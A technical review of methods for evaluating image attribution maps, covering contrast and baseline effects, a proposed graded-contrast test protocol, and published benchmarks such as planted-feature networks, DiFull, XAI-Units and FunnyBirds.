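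### Contrast involves the background too

The contrast t − b depends on the background as much as on the target. Darkening the background by 0.01 changes the output exactly as brightening the target by 0.01 does, so the two derivatives are equal and opposite:

∂f/∂t = f′(c) and ∂f/∂b = −f′(c)

Suppose the target covers 10 pixels and the background 90, and the model compares their average brightness. At a contrast of 0.1, each target pixel has a derivative of 0.32 and each background pixel has a derivative of −0.036. These add up to about 3.2 for the target and −3.2 for the background, so half of the absolute attribution lies outside the target. A test that measures the share of attribution inside a target mask would therefore give this correct map 50%, but would give 100% to a map that wrongly left out the background.

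*Saliency Cards* (2022) warns about the same error in tests that use a human-defined ground truth. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which an empty area matters. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom, a classifier can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top. The paper therefore counts every place where a watermark could appear as part of the correct answer. In a pop-out display, the correct answer should similarly include whatever the classifier compares the target with, which may be the distractors, the empty background or both. Changing each separately and recording the output would show which of them the classifier uses.

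The usual indices cannot show how the gradient map changes with contrast. For the absolute gradient at a contrast of 0.1, the Saliency Index is

SI = (0.32 − 0.036) / 0.036 = 8

At a contrast of 0.8, the averages inside and outside the target have fallen to 0.0138 and 0.0015, but the index is still 8 because both averages contain the factor f′(c), which cancels when one is divided by the other. The global saliency index, which uses the background in place of the distractors, stays at 0.8 for the same reason. Integrated Gradients with a zero-contrast baseline gives the background a score of zero at every contrast, so computing the Saliency Index would require dividing by zero.

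Scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 also removes the change, so a test of graded contrast needs the raw values. After scaling, the target is 1 and the background 0 at every contrast, and the pictures are identical even though the gradient has fallen by more than 95%. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their own pictures of gradients show only how the scores are distributed among pixels, not how large the scores are.

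### Fill values

A perturbation method replaces the target with a fill value, which has its own contrast with the background. For a target of 0.6 on a background of 0.5, the output is 0.20. If the fill value is 0.5, the target disappears, the output drops to 0, and the target's score is +0.20. If the fill value is black, the contrast becomes −0.5 and the output rises to 0.86. The score is then 0.20 − 0.86 = −0.66, as if the target were evidence against the class.

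The error, if it is one, depends on both the model and the fill. A model that responded only to targets brighter than the background would return 0 for the black patch, so the score would be +0.20 with either fill. With the original model, a target of 0.2 on a background of 0.1 scores zero when the fill is black, because the black patch contrasts with the background as much as the target did.

Other methods that use black as the reference give still different scores for the display with a target of 0.6. In the table, the target and the background are two regions that a method can show or black out, and RISE is assumed to black out each one half the time.

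| Method | Target, black reference | Background, black reference | Target, reference in background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | −0.66 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Integrated Gradients brightens both regions together, so the contrast never exceeds 0.1. However, the method then multiplies the average slope of 2 by each region's full brightness. The target's Shapley value is the average change in output from showing the target when the background is visible (−0.66) and when it is black (+0.90). RISE scores each region by an average output instead of a difference, so both regions get nearly the same score. The results of all four methods agree about the target once the reference has the background's colour.

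Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions should depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. They count this dependence as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only valid one. On that view, −0.66 correctly measures the target's contribution relative to a black patch. It is still a poor guide for a developer who wants to know whether the model detected the target.

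A shift in overall brightness has a similar effect. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves the contrast and the output unchanged, but it raises the target's Integrated Gradients score from 1.20 to 1.40 when the baseline is black. *Robust Explainability* (2021) requires a map to stay the same when an input transformation does not affect the network, and Integrated Gradients fails by that standard. Yet the rise is expected with a black baseline, because the brighter display is further from black. A baseline that matches the display's background avoids the conflict.

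Nielsen and colleagues raise the further objection that fill values create sharp contrasts absent from the network's training data. These contrasts can also distort the results, but the worked model has no training data and its output is correct for every image, so the sign reversal would remain even for a network trained on images with black patches.

The size of the patch matters even with the right fill. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows occlusion maps of a photograph that highlight the main subject only with the larger grey patches. In the worked model, covering half of the target with a patch in the background colour halves the average contrast. The covered half scores 0.14 both at a contrast of 0.1, where the output falls from 0.20 to 0.06, and at a contrast of 0.8, where it falls from 0.94 to 0.80. Occlusion scores follow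 the contrast-response curve only if the patch covers the whole target.

### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for testing an attribution method on graded contrast. A limited literature search found no published experiment that carries out the whole procedure, so it is a proposal, not an established test.

1. Train a classifier to report whether a display contains an odd item, using displays with many different contrasts, and freeze its weights. Use the raw score for "present" as the output throughout.
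2. Draw a series of displays that differ only in the target's contrast, including one at zero contrast. Keep the target's position and the surroundings fixed within the series.
3. Run the classifier on every display to obtain the curve S(c).
4. Calculate the correct answer for the method under test. For the plain gradient, it is the slope of the curve. For methods that measure a contribution relative to zero contrast, it is S(c) − S(0). For a different fill value, it is S(c) minus the output with that fill.
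5. Make an attribution map of every display and keep the raw, signed values. Add them up over the target mask to get the map energy, and add up the surroundings separately.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the map energy and the correct answer across contrasts, then compare their actual amounts.
7. Repeat the steps with a feature that the classifier cannot see, as a zero control.
8. Repeat them with a copy of the classifier whose weights are random.
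9. Use several series with the target in different positions, and report each one as well as the average.

With more contrasts, a perfect rank correlation is less likely to occur by chance. A random map would rank three displays correctly one time in six, but seven only one time in 5,040.

Step 6 compares amounts because a rank correlation cannot detect a constant error. With a black fill on a background of 0.5, the target's score in the worked model rises from −0.66 at a contrast of 0.1 to −0.36 at 0.2 and −0.06 at 0.4, so its rank correlation with the output is perfect even though every score is negative. The error is obvious at zero contrast, where the method gives −0.86 to a target that isn't there.

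For the zero control, the tester can add a greyscale conversion step in front of the classifier, then vary the target's colour without changing its grey value. The classifier's output cannot change, so the map energy should not change either. The energy may still be above zero, because the target's brightness may matter. A rank correlation is undefined when one series is constant, so the tester should instead compare the range of the map energy in this control with its range in the main series.

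*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) shows why such a control is useful. One of its tests uses an image with two patches, either of which is enough to produce the full output, so a good map should mark both. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, marked both, but in a separate test it also marked a feature that had no influence on the output. The paper concludes that fair sharing of credit is not why such a method marks both patches. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to mark only one of the two.

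The random copy of the classifier is a stricter control here than in earlier work. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, extended a test that randomises a network one layer at a time and checks whether the map changes. They count a map as changed if its structural similarity to the original, a score that is 1 for identical images, falls below 0.99. They took this threshold from people's ratings of pictures of different quality, so it reflects what viewers notice rather than how much the network changed. They present it as a minimal requirement. With a contrast series, the tester can measure the random network's own response curve and check whether the map follows it. If the random network happens to respond to brightness, a good map should show that.

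### Methods that pass by construction

Some methods cannot fail the main comparison unless the software contains a mistake. Raising the contrast brightens all target pixels equally, so by the chain rule their signed gradients always sum to the slope of the curve. Occlusion that covers the whole target with the background colour repeats the measurement that produced S(c) − S(0). Integrated Gradients with a matching baseline gives zero to every pixel outside the target, because those pixels do not differ from the baseline. By completeness, the target's total must then equal S(c) − S(0), apart from small numerical integration errors.

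The comparison is more informative for maps in their usual form. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues use absolute values, so they no longer correspond to the slope. For example, two pixels with derivatives of 5.0 and −4.9 add up to 0.1 in the signed map but 9.9 in the absolute one. SmoothGrad, RISE, LIME and any method with a black baseline can also fail the comparison.

For Grad-CAM, the response curve alone does not determine the correct answer. Consider two networks that both compute f(c) and have a single cell in their last convolutional layer. In the first, the cell's activation is already f(c), and the final step passes it on unchanged. In the second, the activation is c², and the final step divides it by c² + 0.04. Grad-CAM multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which gives:

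| Contrast | Output of both networks | Grad-CAM, first network | Grad-CAM, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The first network's Grad-CAM map follows the target's contribution. The second network's map follows f(1 − f), so it fades at high contrast. The two networks give the same output for every image, but a developer who saw only the maps could easily think that the second had stopped responding to the target. A tester can still check whether Grad-CAM tracks the target's contribution in a given network, but the result would not apply to another network with the same response.

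### The nearest published experiments

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest, because it varies the visibility of a feature and scores attribution maps at each level. They trained ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, after replacing the labels with random ones. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, so that only the alteration could predict the label. They used five kinds of alteration, each at five levels:

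| Alteration | Levels |
|---|---|
| Blurring of the edges | 2 to 10 pixels |
| Dimming of the centre | 0.1 to 0.3 in brightness |
| Change of hue in a stripe | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Random pixels in a stripe | 2% to 10% of pixels |
| Watermark | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

For each alteration, they trained four groups of five networks. Within a group, the affected area stayed the same and only the visibility differed. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and measured the share of absolute attribution that fell inside the area. This share rose consistently with visibility only for SHAP on watermarks.

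This does not show whether the maps followed the networks' responses. Each network was trained on a single level of visibility, and a network trained on faint dimming may respond to it as strongly as another network responds to obvious dimming. Zhou and colleagues expected visibility not to affect a good map, as long as the network used the feature. The attribution share, like the Saliency Index, also does not measure changes in a map's size.

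*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) varied the strength of a signal in synthetic images. With no signal present, none of the maps resembled the signal's pattern. With a strong signal, SHAP, LIME and two other methods also marked the right half of the image, which had no statistical relation to the label. The paper counts this as an error because its ground truth is the pattern in the data. But a classifier can use such an area to cancel noise that the area shares with the signal. The area then influences the output, so marking it would be correct by the standard of model sensitivity.

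Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, measured graded responses without attribution maps. They used an image-editing model to darken the fur or the background in a photograph step by step, and averaged the absolute change in a cat-or-dog classifier's output per step. They compared three classifiers, trained on ordinary photographs, on only dark cats and light dogs, and on only light cats and dark dogs.

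| Classifier | Effect of fur colour | Effect of background | Did darker fur change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

They also shuffled the order of the steps 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an effect as large. All six effects were statistically significant, including the smallest, which was less than a hundredth of the effect of fur colour. A similar test would suit the protocol, but a significant result would show only that the map changes systematically with contrast, not that it changes by the right amount.

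## Sensitivities fixed by the training data or the model's design

A tester can fix a classifier's sensitivities in advance instead of measuring them after training. One way is to alter the training images so that only one feature predicts the label, which forces any accurate classifier to use that feature. Another is to build a network in which some pixels have no path to the output. Birchfield's white squares only partly met the requirement that a single feature predict the label, because the network could also learn from the automobiles themselves.

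### Sixteen benchmarks, no agreed best method

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image benchmarks with a built-in correct answer. Twelve train a network to recognise some element, and the attribution should fall on that element. Three set the importance of several elements beforehand. In one, the network detects whether a circle covers more area than a square, so the circle's pixels should have positive scores and the square's pixels negative ones. The last benchmark, FunnyBirds, removes parts of computer-drawn birds and records how the output changes.

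The review also sorts the benchmarks by how detailed their ground truth is. Twelve mark only which pixels matter, one ranks regions, and three give each pixel a number or at least a sign. Most therefore cannot test whether the amount of attribution is correct. For example, a map that gave a bright bar the same score at every contrast would still match a yes-or-no mask.

Together the benchmarks tested 32 explanation methods, and their results differ on which is best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that a method's performance depends heavily on the model and the dataset. They also observe that some methods never ranked first, and take this as a possible sign of unreliability. This is weak evidence, since 13 of the 32 methods were tested in only one benchmark and had only one chance to rank first. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, the most widely tested, appear in eleven each.

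### Planted features and random labels

The bird experiments by Zhou and colleagues address a weakness of earlier benchmarks. One earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, on the assumption that the network would use the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so its accuracy could not show which of the two it relied on.

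Their solution is to spoil the original labels. They keep each label with probability r and otherwise flip it, then plant the new feature according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label, so the expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most 50%. The test sets had 200 images per pair of species. The probability of guessing 95% of them correctly is about 1 in 10⁴⁴, so a network that accurate must be using the planted feature.

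They trained 100 networks this way, each on a random pair of similar species and one of the five alterations. Seventy reached more than 95% accuracy.

For these networks, a good map should put close to 100% of its attribution inside the altered region, whatever the region's size. A random map would put in a percentage about equal to the percentage of the image that the region covers. None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution inside the region on average when the region covered 40% of the image, but its success depended strongly on the type of alteration.

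The maps often showed a watermark's influence more clearly when it was present than when its absence was evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and predicts "negative" by default when it finds none. LIME also has difficulty with absent watermarks because covering part of an image can hide a watermark but can hardly create one. A developer could therefore easily misread the reason for a negative prediction.

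They also made maps at several stages of training. As accuracy rises above 50%, the network must be relying more on the planted feature, so the feature's share of attribution should rise too. This share rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations, the trend was slight or noisy. This test follows the same network as its reliance grows, unlike the comparison of faint and obvious alterations. But accuracy is only a rough measure of that reliance, because the network's output can keep growing after every prediction is correct.

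In another 120 networks, they varied r from 0.5 to 1, which gradually restored the birds as a useful clue. To decide how much attribution the planted feature M should then receive, they calculated its Shapley value. The payoff a(·) is the accuracy available from M, from the original image O, or from both:

v(M) = ½ · [a(M) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M and O) are 1, a(nothing) is 0.5, and a(O) is at most r. Dividing v(M) by the total of 0.5 shows that the planted feature should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r = 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as expected as r rose, but the plain gradient's share did so only on images that contained the watermark.

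This standard describes the data more than the classifier. When r = 1, the birds alone predict every label, so a classifier can be perfect while ignoring the watermark. The formula still gives a(M) = 1 for that classifier, because all images with a watermark share a label and the classifier gets them right. The watermark's share is then 50%, although erasing it would change nothing. Zhou and colleagues call the value of a(M) somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. We can be sure what the model uses only for the networks trained with r = 0.5.

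### Digits in two possible places

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the plain gradient on the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a patch of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions.

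The gradient maps nevertheless marked the patch as well as the digit, for both a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that all had the digit at the top, the maps marked only the digit. They concluded that gradients "leak", meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

They then studied a simpler version of the problem. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. For a network with an extremely wide hidden layer, they proved that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at the first five positions and zero at the other five. Networks they trained with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

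Whether this is an error depends on what the map should show. A classifier that simply adds up the first five numbers is always right:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its derivative is correctly 1 at all five positions, because raising any of the zeros by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1. Gradient times input attributes the whole output to the one nonzero number. The leak therefore occurs because the gradient measures sensitivity correctly but does not measure contribution. In BlockMNIST, multiplying by the input might not remove the leak, because the lines in the patch have pixel values above zero.

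Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image gave gradient maps that marked only the digit. The attribution method was the same, but the training had changed the function the network computed. A score for the plain gradient on BlockMNIST therefore depends on the network's training, even when accuracy is nearly perfect.

### Captions that a network may ignore

A network may not use a feature even if it predicts the label perfectly. In an experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, researchers wrote the class name at the bottom of each picture and trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether they had relied on the caption or the picture. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture, even when every training caption was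 correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture.

The researchers then asked 50 people to judge from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad attribution maps how important the picture and the caption were to a network. People correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The two methods never both led them to the right answer.

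The 52% could mean that the maps were wrong, that people could not read them, or both. Adding up the attribution over the caption would have tested the maps without relying on people to read them. A different kind of explanation closely matched the networks' measured reliance. It took the derivative of the class score along a direction in the network's activations that represented "caption" or "cab", so it did not need to assign attribution to individual pixels.

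### Thirteen methods on four datasets

*Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on four sets of images. In the first, a green rectangle in the bottom right corner of a traffic-sign picture determined the class. The second contained cartoon characters, with yellow eyes for villains and white eyes for heroes. The third had red and green traffic lights, and the fourth had ImageNet photographs in 50 classes.

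If the correct region has p pixels, the score is the share of the map's p highest-valued pixels that fall inside it. The table gives the average scores for ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Fast-CAM combines maps from several layers.

| Method | Green rectangle | Eye colour | Traffic lights | ImageNet |
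|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Grad-CAM does better than the plain gradient on ImageNet but much worse on eyes and traffic lights. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues trust the ImageNet results least, because nobody knows whether the networks use the whole object, part of it or the background. Grad-CAM's coarse maps also suit large objects better than small ones such as eyes.

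The traffic lights are a less certain case than they seem, because a network could recognise "green" by the dark lamp at the top of the housing. The red lamp is normally at the top and the green one at the bottom. The masks cover only the lit lamp, so a map that correctly highlighted the dark one would be scored as wrong.

For the green rectangle, Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Poly-CAM have the same scores in the published table as four other methods, to four decimal places, on all three networks. This is probably a copying error, and it matters because the paper names Eigen Grad-CAM as one of the two best methods on that dataset.

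The researchers also moved and enlarged the rectangle after training. On a small convolutional network, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the two guided methods kept marking the original corner, while most of the others marked the rectangle's new position. The paper treats the original corner as correct because the rectangle appeared only there during training. But a convolutional network can respond to a green patch wherever it appears. Recording the output for each new position would have shown whether this network did.

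### What high accuracy leaves open

With random labels, high accuracy proves that a network uses the planted feature, but not which of the feature's pixels it uses. The watermark in the bird photographs was the text "IMG" in white, followed by four random digits in black, at a random place inside a rectangle. A network could detect the watermark from the white letters alone. Zhou and colleagues count attribution anywhere in the rectangle as correct, so their score does not distinguish a map that marks those letters from one that marks the digits or the empty space around them.

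A stricter score can give a faithful map a low value. Suppose the planted feature is a bright square of 100 pixels and the network uses only one of them. A perfect map is zero everywhere except at that pixel. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues score a map by the fraction of its 100 highest pixels that fall inside the square. Here 99 of those pixels would be chosen arbitrarily from the zeros, so the score could be as low as 0.01. The same map would have 100% of its attribution inside the square.

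Accuracy also says nothing about how strongly the output depends on the feature. Let c be the contrast of the planted square, 0 in one class and 0.2 in the other, and let a positive score mean "present":

S(c) = k · (c − 0.1)

Every positive value of k gives 100% accuracy, but the slope is k, so a network with k = 100 is a hundred times as sensitive as one with k = 1. A faithful gradient map should reflect this difference. Accuracy therefore cannot be used to determine the sensitivities needed for a test with graded contrast.

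In the green rectangle test, all three networks were more than 99% accurate, but the plain gradient scored 0.66 on the small network, 0.81 on ResNet-50 and 0.90 on VGG16. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues suspect that the larger networks relied more narrowly on the corner. If so, the gradient may have described the small network correctly despite the lower score. It could equally have described that network less well, and the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

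### Networks with severed connections

Designing the network removes some of this uncertainty. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, starts from a popular test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. A map for one class should mark the photograph of that class, and the score is the share of positive attribution in that photograph's cell. A uniform map scores 0.25. In one such grid with two breeds of dog, the occlusion map for one breed marked both dogs. The map could be wrong, or the other dog could have raised the network's score for that breed.

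In their version, called DiFull, the network processes the four photographs separately, and each has its own classification output. The output for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution there is wrong. To make the test harder, they put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right. The methods differed as follows:

| Method | Result on the disconnected grid |
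|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Almost no attribution outside the correct photograph |
| Occlusion | Good, with small errors where the patch overlaps two photographs |
| Grad-CAM and similar methods | Marked both photographs of the repeated class |
| Layer-CAM | Did not mark the second photograph |
| RISE | Noisy maps for about half of the images |

Gradient methods always pass this test because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Passing therefore doesn't show that they are accurate inside the correct photograph, where Rao and colleagues say their test cannot be used to judge a map. On the ordinary grid, these methods placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it.

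Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has activations of 1 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0 elsewhere. Only the top left cell affects the output, with a gradient of 4. The average gradient is 1, and Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by it, which gives 1 in both corners. Layer-CAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 4 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right.

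RISE scores pixels by an average output, so a pixel with no influence gets the overall average instead of zero, and using more masks would not fix this. If that average is 0.4 and visible pixels in the correct photograph raise it to 0.5, the correct cell receives 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 · 0.4), or 29% of the attribution. Subtracting the overall average from the map would remove this error.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the test to seven networks and found the same pattern. It also added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the approach behind ViTLRP and MambaLRP, and LRP did well too. But LRP's rules for passing the score back depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes, and the paper points out that one could construct an equivalent network in which LRP assigns relevance to a disconnected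 photograph.

Setting connection weights to zero is also more reliable than blacking out pixels. As Rao and colleagues note, zero weights block all signal through those connections, but a network can still respond to the shape and position of a black patch.

### Handcrafted networks

A handcrafted network provides a more complete ground truth, because its designer chooses every weight and so knows the whole function. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs such networks with synthetic data, and each pair tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one part of a program. One network adds up weighted inputs, another contains inputs that cancel each other, and others compute logical rules such as AND and OR. All of these networks take tabular data rather than images.

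Lee and colleagues ran the attribution methods on these networks and on ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions (lower is better).

| Method | Cancelling inputs, handcrafted | Cancelling inputs, trained | OR rule, handcrafted | OR rule, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
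| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

KernelSHAP and the sampled values both estimate Shapley values, so most of the difference between them presumably comes from approximation error. With the handcrafted network, every method in the table had zero error on the weighted sum, the simplest case.

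The tests also exposed a mistake in Captum, a widely used software library. DeepLIFT, a method that divides the output's difference from a reference among the inputs, should ignore inputs that raise all class scores equally. Captum's version had an error of 62.9 on a network with such inputs because it applied a correction step to the softmax outputs instead of the raw class scores. Applying the step to the raw scores reduced the error to zero. The researchers could not have been sure that a trained network ignored those inputs.

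Knowing the function still doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Consider a network in which input c cancels input x:

f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 10c)

At x = 1 and c = 1 the output is 0. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to each, because the output is 0 along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values give +0.5 to x and −0.5 to c. Removing one input at a time gives 0 to x and −1 to c. Lee and colleagues derive the attributions they treat as correct by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and that choice favours some definitions of attribution over others.

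### The cost in realism

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that handcrafted networks may not behave like trained ones. For the OR rule, gradient times input has by far the largest error on the handcrafted network, but on the trained network it is about as good as LIME and better than KernelSHAP. For cancelling inputs, the sampled Shapley values clearly lead on the handcrafted network, while Integrated Gradients is slightly ahead on the trained one. The researchers suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer of the gradients vanish. A ranking from handcrafted networks may therefore mislead someone choosing a method for a real classifier. The trained networks also made errors, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

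For images, *XAI-Units* has to rely on networks trained to classify shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, 94–96% of the attribution fell on the object for a convolutional network, but only 68–71% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses distant patches more freely. If so, its maps may be correct and the object mask may be the wrong standard for judging them, since the transformer's design doesn't prevent it from using the background.

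Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, built networks for images with a design that does rule this out. Their networks predict directions instead of classes. Each image of 64 by 64 pixels has two halves, which pass through separate branches. One half determines an angle θ and the other a length m, and the network outputs

z = m · (sin θ, cos θ)

A final step takes the angle of z and discards its length, so pixels in the second half can change the raw output but never the prediction. The researchers measured the share of attribution on the half that can affect the prediction, for angles and for two harder tasks.

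| Method | Angle | Direction in space | Rotation in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, raw outputs | 0.50 | 0.28 | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM, predicted direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME, adapted to directions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

When the model predicted directions in space, Grad-CAM on the raw outputs put 72% of its attribution on pixels that could not affect the prediction. Those pixels did affect the raw outputs, so the error came from explaining the raw outputs instead of the prediction. Bin Zaqy and Bent point out that classifiers have a milder version of this problem, because adding a constant to all class scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If a patch raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, a map of the "dog" score will highlight the patch even though the prediction stays the same.

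The size of the error depends on the separation that makes the answer certain. When one ordinary network processed both halves, the Grad-CAM results for raw outputs and predicted directions differed by at most 0.007. Those networks also differed in depth and size, so the researchers tested sharing within a single design by mixing activations from the angle half into the branch that computes the length. They did this in seven steps from 0 to 90%, with five networks at each step. As the mixing increased, the gap between the two kinds of output shrank from 0.63 to 0.40 for plain gradient maps.

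The mixing ran in one direction only, so the second half still had no influence on the angle. Mixing in both directions would have been closer to an ordinary network, but the known answer would no longer have held. At 90%, the second half, which was meant to be irrelevant, would have influenced the prediction 10.8 times as strongly as the first.

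## Sensitivities measured by removing parts of the image

A tester can also measure what a classifier uses on a given image by removing one part, running the classifier again and subtracting. If f(x) is the class score for image x, the importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If the score for "flamingo" is 7 for the whole bird and 4 without the beak, the beak's importance is 3. The importance is negative if removing the part raises the score. This ground truth describes the classifier, so it holds even if the classifier is often wrong or relies on something it should ignore. The main difficulty is that something has to fill the space where the part was.

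### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes a part of a cartoon bird, such as its beak, by rendering the same scene without it. The new image shows whatever the part was hiding, so there is no space to fill. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, rendered from 3D models. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, and chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from image to image.

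Even when a part is removed cleanly, a network trained only on complete birds might give a beakless bird a lower score either because the beak was evidence or because the image is unlike its training data. Subtracting the scores cannot separate these two causes. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts can fit several species, so they counted every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer, with equal weight. After this training, a bird without a beak resembles the training data, so a drop in its score should reflect the loss of the beak.

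They checked the background in the same way. In the three standard networks, at least 99% of the background objects could be removed without lowering the class score by 5%. Tests that use object masks usually have to assume that the background has little effect on the score.

Hesse and colleagues score an attribution map by adding up the attribution within each of the five parts and ranking the parts by these sums. They then compute the rank correlation between this order and the order of measured importance, and rescale it so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance.

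| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The best result for ResNet-50, 0.59, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The same maps did much better when scored only on whether they marked the right parts. On average, Integrated Gradients marked 92% of a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods find important areas but do not reliably show how important each one is. They add that one number per part may be too crude a description of the network.

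### Black-and-white birds

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to time series, tables and binary images. For the images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background, at 256 × 256 pixels. Some species differed only in colour, so they dropped three species and kept 47. They froze the convolutional layers of a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained new final layers. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89.

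They painted a part of the image black and assigned the resulting change in output to every pixel in that part. They then compared this reference map with the maps of six attribution methods, using three scores from gaze research: SIM, KL divergence and a version of AUC that compares pixels in the important parts with randomly chosen ones. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both used a black reference image.

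| Method | SIM (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

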